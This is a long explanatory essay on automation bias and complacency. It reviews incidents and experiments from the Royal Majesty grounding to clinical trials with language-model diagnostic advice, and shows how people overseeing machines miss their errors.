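Shortly after 10:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer again took no action, and the ship went through it. At 10:20 the ship swerved unexpectedly. The master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar set to a 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard right turn, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

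The NTSB attributed the accident to the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the signs he had. Nobody suspected a problem for most of the voyage. In the last two hours, the lookouts reported signs of one to an officer, but he took the display as proof that nothing was wrong.

### Bainbridge's ironies

STN Atlas had anticipated part of the problem, warning in its manual that a navigator who monitors a faultless system may lose interest in monitoring it. The company suggested automating the monitoring as well in the future. The position alarm already did some of the monitoring, but it became useless when the cable came loose.

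The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave operators the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. The operators must then watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes them worse at taking over because they lose skills they no longer practice, and they have to use those skills in unusual conditions, when the job is hardest. If designers installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operators do, the operators may also be unable to tell whether its decisions are good.

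Bainbridge observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The traditional remedy is to make operators keep a log, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly positions on the Royal Majesty's chart are a good example of this.

The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. Majesty Cruise Line, the ship's owner, gave the second officer three weeks of on-the-job training, with no classroom or simulator course on the navigation system. He learned from routine operation, so he probably had little practice recognizing a malfunction.

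Bainbridge doubted that people can monitor machines well, partly because of research on vigilance. Norman Mackworth began this work during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signs of submarines. In experiments he published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reported its rare double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Later researchers found a similar decline in many other monitoring tasks. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that vigilance is hard and stressful mental work, so the decline may not be due simply to boredom.

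Declining vigilance explains little of what happened on the Royal Majesty. A new officer came on watch every four hours, and each looked directly at the GPS display. The lookouts, whose task was most like Mackworth's, reported the lights and the discolored water.

Automation can also make a problem harder to handle after someone has noticed it. *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) discusses what Wiener called "clumsy automation", which helps people when they have little to do and gives them extra work when they are busiest. In one of the paper's cases, a controller noticed a leak of hydraulic fluid during a space shuttle launch. The team quickly had to inform colleagues, plan how to protect the equipment and decide whether to abort. Having to attend to a computer at such a moment can make people miss something else.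 The Royal Majesty's bridge stayed quiet almost to the end because nobody had recognized the problem.

### When a machine's reliability never varies

Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues tested whether people watch a machine less closely when it performs consistently (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). An earlier report in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

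In the experiment, 24 adults did three tasks at once on a simulated flight display. They used a joystick to keep a target centered and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. A computer monitored four gauges for them and corrected the malfunctions it detected. Each 10-minute block had 16 malfunctions. When the computer missed one, the participants had 10 seconds to catch it, and a green "OK" light stayed on throughout.

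For one group, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of this group, and 9 for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block. The experimenters told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable.

Both groups had been good at the gauge task when they did it by hand, and they did not differ significantly in the first block with the computer. In each of the other 11 blocks, the group whose computer varied in reliability caught a significantly larger share of the malfunctions that the computer missed. That group's detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the other group's stayed low. When the experimenters switched the automatic monitoring off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the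 other group.

Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that unchanging experience reinforces that attitude. A computer that keeps changing prevents the attitude from settling. They call the state that results when it does settle "complacency", although they inferred it from missed malfunctions and did not measure it separately.

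Attention must also be part of the explanation. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the computer's reliability. Participants in the main experiment had two other tasks to do as well. The Royal Majesty's officers were sailing in good weather and had less excuse for missing a failure, but their machine was also far more reliable than one that misses two malfunctions every 10 minutes.

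*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it. The review links complacency to automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of warning, instead of looking for evidence themselves.

### Recruiters with a better AI

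If people pay less attention to a machine that performs well, improving the machine might make the final decisions worse. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, reports an early test of this with AI. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each for a software engineering post and asked them to choose candidates solely on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers.

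He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI systems. One was essentially perfect, one was right about 85% of the time and one about 75%. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was. They reviewed four applications without it, then eight with it, and after each of these 12 they learned whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which they received no feedback. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

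Recruiters with the 75% system made more accurate decisions than those with the 85% system. They also spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. More experienced recruiters accounted for these effects.

But "falling asleep" may be the wrong description of what went wrong. A recruiter who copied every recommendation from the 85% system would have been right about 85% of the time. If the recruiters with the 75% system did better than that, they must have added at least 10 percentage points to their AI's own accuracy. If they didn't, the recruiters with the better system must have scored below 85%, so they lost accuracy by overruling the AI when it was right.

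Some evidence supports overruling human judgment. Experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the higher-quality AI, and Dell'Acqua reports that their independence was a disadvantage with the perfect system. Every departure from a perfect system is a mistake, so those recruiters would have done better by relying less on their own judgment. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether it is better for the human to be asleep.

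Popular accounts have gone further than the paper's own summary. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua's summary makes only the first comparison. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* adds that he does not recommend simply using worse AI. It suggests alternatives that the experiment did not test, such as having people examine a case before they see the recommendation.

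### When checking less is reasonable

Dell'Acqua's explanation does not assume that anyone is lazy or irrational. In his mathematical model, a recruiter earns 1 for a correct decision and can pay *C* to examine the application, and examining it always reveals the right answer. The recruiter should examine it only when the probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's signal, is between *C* and 1 − *C*.

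Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. If the AI is 85% sure, following it is worth 0.85 on average and checking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so she checks and is always right. If a better AI is 95% sure, following it is worth 0.95, so she stops checking and is wrong one time in 20. She is better off, but her employer now gets a correct decision 95% of the time instead of 100%. The problem is that she has to do the checking, while much of the harm from mistakes falls on her employer. The model exaggerates how much checking helps, because real recruiters can examine an application carefully and still misjudge it.

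In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a related objection to research on complacency. They argued that people are complacent only if they check a machine less often than an ideal monitor would. A missed failure does not prove they did, because even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them fails.

The gauge experiment partly answers this objection. An ideal monitor should look more often at a computer that misses seven malfunctions in a block than at one that misses two, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the people using each. The computer whose reliability varied missed four or five per block on average, midway between the other two, yet people caught more of its failures. Participants seem to have responded more to the pattern of reliability than to the number of failures. But with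 only 24 participants split among four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the number of failures.

The Royal Majesty's officers trusted the GPS because it had worked well for about three years. That record was reassuring about the noisy failures they had seen, but it was little evidence about silent ones, which may go unrecorded because nothing signals them.

If each officer had compared GPS with Loran-C once per four-hour watch, the error would have been around four miles by the second or third comparison, about a day before the grounding. The navigator expected the two systems to agree to within a mile near Bermuda. The officers instead plotted a GPS position every hour, and even plotting one every minute would not have revealed the drift.

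## Flight planners given a flawed computer plan

The Royal Majesty's officers trusted equipment that had lost its signal, but a machine can also give bad advice when all its parts are working. A program that plans well in the situations its designers expected may plan badly in others. Engineers call this weakness "brittleness", and the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested how well that safeguard works with airline pilots in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*.

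Airliners rarely fly their original route exactly. When a storm grows or a passenger falls ill, the pilots work out a change with air traffic controllers and with dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. There may be a great many routes around a storm, and they differ in fuel use, flight time and distance from the bad weather.

The researchers built a planning program that ran on two screens. One showed a map with the aircraft, the possible routes and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour later. The other showed the time, fuel and turbulence for each route. In the simplest version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on successive waypoints, and the computer worked out the details. A second version could also search for routes. The pilot set limits on turbulence and rain, and the program found the shortest route within them. A third, automatic version could do all this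 too, but it began each case by showing a suggested route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

Thirty pilots took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version and gave everyone the same four cases in the same order. The pilots thought aloud as they worked. Those with the automatic version knew they could accept the computer's route, keep the original one or make their own.

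### The route between two storms

In the third case, an aircraft had just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, with scattered thunderstorms in its path. Some reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet higher than the aircraft could fly. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two might have merged and closed the gap. The program did not account for that possibility because it treated the forecast as certain. If a pilot set the program to allow light turbulence and rain, it found a western route, which the researchers considered better.

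| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Drawing and search | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The suggestion seems to have led some pilots to a bad choice, but the numbers are small. Suppose five of the 20 pilots in the first and last groups would have flown east whichever version they had. Dividing the 20 at random into two groups of ten would then split those five at least as unevenly as four to one about 30% of the time. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these choices. They close by stressing that a design could induce 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. However, one pilot in ten chose it without any suggestion.

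Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out a route in a different direction from the one it suggested, significantly more than in the other groups. Several produced the western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes on the last third of the flight. They saw no other option, so they went back to the computer's route without considering that the storms beside it might move. The program had chosen that route because the forecast showed no turbulence on it, so comparing routes by forecast turbulence was bound to favor it. One pilot who flew east said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

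Drawing a route by hand did not guarantee a good one either. The pilot in the first group who chose the eastern route had built it leg by leg, considering only the next waypoint each time. He never compared the whole route with one to the west, though he too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another pilot in that group drew a route all the way around the eastern side of the storms, which required 24% more fuel than the western route.

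### How an early plan changes what people look at

The first case shows the effect of a suggestion more clearly. A line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, Illinois, and all 30 pilots decided to pass north of it. In each group whose program could find routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which turned south soon after the storm. Of the ten pilots who had to draw their own route, two took that one and six stayed farther north. The difference was statistically significant.

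Layton and colleagues traced the difference between the pilots to a single waypoint. A pilot who was drawing a route had to decide whether to turn towards the destination there or fly further first. He zoomed in to decide, and the enlarged map showed that the early turn ran close to the forecast storm. He then wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others never had to make that decision, which would have led them to zoom in. They looked at the computer's finished route on a map of the whole country, where it appeared to clear the storm.

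The researchers regard "overreliance" as too shallow an explanation because it suggests that the pilots trusted the computer too much, whereas the difference lay in what each version led them to look at and ask. In the terms used by Klein's group, the computer's route gave the pilots a frame, which guided their search for data. They checked the time, fuel and weather along that route and found nothing wrong. The evidence comes partly from what the pilots said aloud, so a pilot who worried about the forecast but didn't mention it would have appeared unworried.

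The researchers made a similar oversight. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about errors in the forecast, but did not realize in advance that this applied to the first case. Both northern routes were reasonable, so nobody chose badly in that case. The drawing group did gain a habit of questioning the forecast, which could matter more in worse weather.

In the second case, the computer's help was useful. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south of a storm into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not opened the wind map. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north, as did nine of the ten who could ask for a route. A version that made pilots do all the planning would lose this benefit.

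Layton and his co-authors therefore suggest that the program could display the best route on each side of a storm. Pilots would have to compare the routes and might look more closely at the weather as they did. The program could also warn pilots when a route came too near a developing storm. But the researchers caution that people may fixate on the options the computer provides and overlook a better one that it doesn't show.

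*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) considers the dispatchers and pilots together. It concludes that a computer suggestion early in a person's own evaluation influences how the person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since dispatchers plan routes for a living and the pilots' flying experience had no apparent relationship with their performance.

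### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias, the reliance on a machine's advice or silence instead of evidence, leads to errors of commission, which are acting on wrong advice, and errors of omission, which are missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The Royal Majesty's officers made an error of omission when no alarm sounded. The pilots who flew east made something like an error of commission, but the definition doesn't fit them exactly because most of them did search for evidence.

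Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to events shown on a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but sometimes it failed to report an event or recommended something that the gauges contradicted.

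Students who had the computer caught 59% of the events it failed to report, while students with only the gauges caught 97% of them. When the computer gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though it went against their training and the gauges were completely reliable.

These results do not mean that people always do better without such a computer. Suppose that people respond to every event the computer reports and to 59% of the rest. If the computer reports a share *r* of all events, they will catch

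*r* + 0.59(1 − *r*)

of them. This equals the unaided 97% when *r* is about 0.93. With a computer that reports 99% of events, people would catch 99.6% overall, but they would still miss two in five of the events that the computer missed. An employer who looked only at the total would see an improvement and might not notice that the person had become a much weaker check on the machine.

The participants were students with little at stake, so the exact percentages may not apply to working pilots. The two kinds of error also need different remedies. Someone who receives wrong advice has something specific to check, and a second source may contradict it. When the computer misses a problem, nothing prompts the person to look for it, so they must check the gauges regularly.

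### Approving what the automation proposes

Many automated systems require a person's approval before they act, which engineers call "management by consent". Approval protects against a mistake only if the person can foresee what the machine will do, so the person may have less control than it appears.

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested this in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction included goals that could not all be met. In others, the automation was about to carry out the instruction inappropriately.

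The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did worst on conflicts in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss conflicts in which it did more than they expected. In their review of the experiment, Klein and colleagues argue that the pilots failed because they could not anticipate how a recommendation would affect the aircraft's later configuration.

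Suppose a pilot enters a new runway and the flight computer also deletes an altitude limit that the controller set earlier. The screen prompts the pilot to confirm the new runway, which is correct. The pilot will notice the missing limit only if he expects to see it. Minutes later, the aircraft may descend too low, although the pilot approved every step.

Olson and Sarter's pilots faced a different difficulty from the planners in the flight-planning experiment. The planners could see the dangerous storms on the map if they looked closely and doubted the forecast, but the pilots had to work out a future state from a proposal that did not describe it. A display showing a proposal's consequences, including any changes the automation would make that the pilots had not requested, would help them more than a reminder to be careful.

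### The machine as critic

A designer can reverse the roles by having the person do the work and the machine comment on it. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and others tested this arrangement in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999). Smith had also worked on the flight-planning experiments.

Their task came from hospital blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist must check whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with a series of red-cell samples, each with a known set of antigens, the markers that antibodies attach to. If the serum does not react with a sample carrying a certain antigen, the matching antibody is probably absent and the technologist can usually rule it out. The remaining antibodies must explain all the reactions. A technologist can easily rule out an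 antibody wrongly, especially when the patient has more than one or a reaction is weak.

The technologists marked their reasoning on the screen as they worked. The program checked these marks and displayed a criticism when it detected a likely mistake, such as ruling out an antibody on insufficient evidence or skipping a final check. A comparison group used the same software with the criticism switched off. On cases the program was equipped to handle, the group that received criticism made no wrong identifications, while the comparison group made many. The group that received criticism also did better on a case the program was not equipped to handle, although some of its members still got it wrong. Klein and colleagues conclude that this design helped people with cases that were difficult for either the machine or people alone.

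A program with incomplete knowledge works better as a critic of a person's plan than as a planner, because a planner can give the person a bad plan to start from. A critic is more likely to miss a mistake or raise a mistaken objection, and by then the person has already examined the evidence and can judge the objection against it.

But the experiment does not show that the person should always go first, because the comparison group received no criticism. To test the order, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the program's answer before starting work. Antibody identification also suits a program that criticizes unusually well, because it has accepted procedures and a correct answer. In the fourth flight-planning case, by contrast, a northern route saved a little fuel and a southern one gave more protection if a storm grew. Pilots disagreed about which was better, so a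 program could not have called either choice a mistake.

People might also come to depend on a critic to catch their errors. If a technologist assumes that the program will flag any error, they may start to treat the lack of a warning as approval. Missing a problem for this reason would be an error of omission, most likely in the unusual cases that the program can't judge. A trial would have to last long enough for such a habit to form.

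### A prediction about early signs of trouble

In their 2005 review, Klein and colleagues cite the flight-planning and blood-bank studies and predict that people given a computer's appraisal of a situation will be slower to notice early signs of trouble than people who have to work out for themselves what is happening. This extends the result about plans to appraisals, which describe the situation rather than recommend an action.

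The first flight-planning case is the closest of these studies to a test. Pilots who built their own routes noticed how near the storm was and considered that it might move, while most of those who received a route did not. But the experiment ended when the pilots chose a route, so it measured what they thought about before a problem had developed, not how long they took to notice the weather getting worse. The experiments by Skitka's and Olson's teams did measure whether people noticed something wrong, but Skitka's computer monitored individual gauges and Olson's automation proposed actions. Neither system gave people an overall assessment that they could have made themselves.

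The prediction may be wrong, because people can become attached to a picture of a situation because they built it. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon came up with its own explanation of the pressure reading and kept to it for the rest of the evening. A computer's appraisal might be easier to abandon, since nobody has to admit a mistake. The appraisal also saves time that a person could spend watching for changes.

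A direct test would give everyone a situation that starts well and slowly deteriorates. A random half would receive the computer's appraisal at the start, and the others would write their own from the same data. The appraisal would have to be correct at first, or the experiment would also test the effect of bad advice. The researchers would record when each person first expressed concern. They would also need to include situations that stay normal, because one group might express concern sooner only because it is more likely to do so even when nothing is wrong.

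### Who should judge first

Later researchers have varied whether people see a machine's judgment before or after making their own. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists use an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional judgment first. Those who recorded a judgment first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

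Committing to an answer first protected people from bad advice but also made them resist good advice, as one would expect if they had become attached to their own view. Recording a first judgment did not make the radiologists take longer, which removes one practical objection to asking for it.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues ran a larger trial, randomly assigning 70 clinicians to diagnose cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Either way, the AI then summarized where the two opinions agreed and differed. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for conventional reference tools. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

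This result is evidence against the idea that seeing a machine's opinion first always makes decisions worse. But the AI scored 90% on its own, so clinicians' average score would tend to rise if they agreed with it more often. The average could therefore rise even if they became worse at detecting its mistakes.

Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and clinicians who see its answer first get 95% of those 90 cases right but only 20% of the other ten. Suppose also that clinicians who judge first get 88% of the 90 right and 50% of the ten. Seeing the answer first gives higher overall accuracy, 87.5% against 84.2%, but clinicians who judge first correct five of the AI's ten mistakes instead of two. A hospital that wants the most correct diagnoses should show clinicians the AI's answer first, but if it relies on them to notice when the AI has started to fail, it has reason to have them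 judge first and to test how they perform when the AI is wrong, as an experiment with nurses did in 2025.

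## Nurses given right and wrong AI predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University studied how people's judgment changes when an AI system performs well, moderately or badly. They published their experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* on 18 June 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025).

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses did a form of remote patient monitoring. Each participant reviewed ten cases from the records of past intensive care patients. A screen showed the patient's background details, vital signs and laboratory results, and the participant rated their concern about the patient from 0 to 10. Participants didn't have to name a diagnosis, so the rating came close to measuring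 problem detection on its own.

The researchers compared four versions of the screen. The first had no AI. The second showed the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. The third had annotations, with the AI highlighting data relevant to the patient's condition. The fourth had both. The AI predicted some of the ten cases well and others badly.

### How performance can fall by more than 100%

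A participant did well by being more concerned about patients who were heading for an emergency than about patients who were not. The researchers expressed the effect of AI as a percentage of how well participants separated the two groups without it. If *G*₀ is the gap in concern without AI and *G* is the gap with it, the change is

(*G* − *G*₀) / *G*₀.

The table applies this to invented ratings, which simplify the researchers' statistical analysis.

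| | Concern for emergency patients | Concern for other patients | Gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7 | 3 | 4 | |
| Accurate prediction | 8.2 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 60% better |
| Misleading prediction | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% worse |
| More misleading prediction | 4.6 | 5.4 | −0.8 | 120% worse |

At a loss of 100%, participants can no longer tell the two groups apart, and at a larger loss they worry more about the patients who are safe than about those who are not.

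The actual results covered almost the same range. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These figures describe the extremes, so they don't show the AI's average effect. Suppose nurses always performed 60% better when the AI was right and 108% worse when it was wrong. They would do better with it on average as long as it was right more than 64% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, their average performance would improve by about 43%, but in the 10% of cases where it was wrong, they could no longer recognize an emergency.

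The AI struggled with some patients whom participants without AI judged easily. Its wrong predictions led participants to misjudge even these easy cases, although the vital signs that would have given the right answer were still on the screen.

Morey and his colleagues conclude that the AI changed how participants thought about the patient. They do not think participants were lazy or had consciously handed the decision to the AI, and their further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably recognize when a prediction was wrong. Their conclusion would fit the flight-planning experiments, in which the computer's route gave pilots a frame that guided what they looked at.

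A simpler possible explanation is that participants formed their own opinions and then moved them part of the way towards the AI's. In the invented example, someone whose own ratings are 7 and 3 sees misleading predictions equivalent to 1 for the emergency patient and 9 for the other. If she gives the AI 40% of the weight, she will rate them 4.6 and 5.4. This produces the 120% loss in the table without any change in how she looks at the patients. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the ratings alone, but they have different remedies. A nurse who averages needs to know when to give the AI less weight, while a nurse whose frame has changed may need to look at the patient before she sees the prediction.

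### Why the annotations hardly helped

Adding annotations that showed the data behind a prediction made no significant difference to the results, even though in some of the cases the annotations pointed away from the prediction. Designers often propose explanations like these as a safeguard against wrong AI advice, on the reasoning that nurses who can see the data should notice when the data don't support the prediction.

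According to Ohio State University, the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo thinks overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. The bar was also easier to use, because a nurse can turn a prediction of 80% into a concern of 8 almost without thinking, but she has to interpret a highlighted heart rate and weigh it against everything else she knows about the patient. The four versions of the screen did not vary how prominent the prediction was, so the experiment cannot show whether the annotations would have had more effect if the bar had been smaller.

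The AI chose what to highlight, so the annotations were not an independent check either. Participants who saw annotations without a prediction also did better with good ones and worse with bad ones, though the effects were weaker. Highlighting the wrong readings can draw attention away from the one that matters.

### Joint activity testing

The Ohio State group calls its approach joint activity testing and has been developing it since 2020, mostly in studies with 20 to 30 participants. The testers assemble increasingly challenging cases from the field in which people will use the machine, including cases on which it does well, moderately and badly. People work through the cases with and without the machine, and the testers report the results separately for each level of machine performance.

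In the joint test, the nurses lost much of their advantage on the cases where the AI most needed correcting. Testing the nurses and the AI separately would have been misleading. Each did well on some cases where the other did poorly, so a manager might have expected them to catch each other's mistakes.

Morey and colleagues also warn against only repairing the faults that tests expose. No set of test cases covers everything that will happen in use, and a repair can introduce a new fault. They would rather designers helped people recognize and recover from failures that nobody predicted. One of their preliminary design principles is that a machine should show people how it fails to match the real situation, even when it cannot detect the mismatch itself. For example, a display might list the readings behind a prediction, so that a nurse could see that they did not include the one that worried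 her.

The method is slow and expensive, and choosing the cases and analyzing the results takes expertise. The researchers are working on software and a guide to make it easier. The method measures how much harm a bad prediction does, but not how often bad predictions occur. A hospital needs both figures to decide whether to use a system, and it would have to get the frequency from the AI's record on a representative sample of patients.

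Only 12 of the experiment's participants were licensed, too few to show whether experience protects people. Participants had brief training with the AI, while a nurse on a ward might have used it for months. Longer use could teach nurses where a system tends to fail, or it could lead them to check it less, as happened with the gauges Parasuraman's participants monitored. Participants also saw historical cases on a screen, without cues they would have at the bedside, such as the mottled skin in the sepsis case. Their ratings had no consequences for anyone, whereas the CONCERN trial followed patients on real wards and counted deaths.

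### Physicians given deliberate errors

Wrong advice can also mislead qualified doctors, even when they can choose whether to look at it. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The experimenters put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

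*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average diagnostic reasoning score of 73.3% in the group that received the errors and 84.9% in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Half of the recommendations contained no planted error, so the drop in score on cases with an error was probably closer to 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

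Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compared bad advice with good advice. Some of the difference may be because good advice helped, and the trial can't establish whether physicians did worse with bad advice than they would have alone. The nursing experiment allowed that comparison because it included a version without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

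The trial does not show that the 20 hours of training were useless. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial had no untrained group, so untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Experience seems to give some protection. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the experimenters had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital would accept far fewer errors than 12 in 40 from a real system, so the experiment shows that experienced readers can be misled, but not how often this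 would happen at work.

The source of the advice may matter less than its content. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. On the Deepwater Horizon, an experienced toolpusher's explanation of a pressure reading similarly influenced the people around him.

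Telling physicians to distrust AI would also have drawbacks, because they also fail to use correct advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians therefore need help telling good advice from bad more than they need a general warning.

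A follow-up trial, described in the 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested two cues meant to provide that help. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also received the cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic expectation. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic-light color and averaged from the judgments of three language models from different families. Physicians who received the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

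The physicians received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The benefit may also be smaller in practice. All three rating models may detect an error that a person plants in a recommendation but miss a language model's own mistake, because models are trained on much of the same text and may share the same errors. Similarly, the autopilot on the Royal Majesty compared two positions that would go wrong in the same way, so their agreement was worthless as evidence. To find out how independent the ratings are, researchers would need to count how often the light turns green for mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own.

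### Can an explanation expose a mistake?

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary prose, which might work better than highlighted vital signs. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists, each of whom diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place instead of planting any. A control group had no AI, and the other radiologists received either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step account of how the model reached its diagnosis.

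| Form of advice | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points higher | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points higher | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points higher | 30% |

Only the step-by-step explanations produced a statistically significant improvement over working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures give that conclusion little support. Radiologists with step-by-step explanations repeated the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who had no real explanation, so the gain must have come largely from something other than catching errors. The model was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step.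 The radiologists may also have accepted more of its correct answers, since their advantage remained after the researchers accounted for whether the model was right.

The list of five did worst, although doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. A list with reasons may give the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and only four to seven per format, so a few especially misleading ones could account for much of the difference.

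Radiologists followed the advice about as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was correct. This suggests that explanations may be a poor safeguard, because radiologists who used them to check the model should have followed its advice less often when the explanation was wrong.

Sánchez suggests that advice is safest when people can check it easily. If a program draws a box around a spot in an image, a doctor can look inside the box and decide. But checking a diagnosis that comes with a fluent argument takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis, so a doctor who couldn't have solved the case alone may be unable to judge the argument. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

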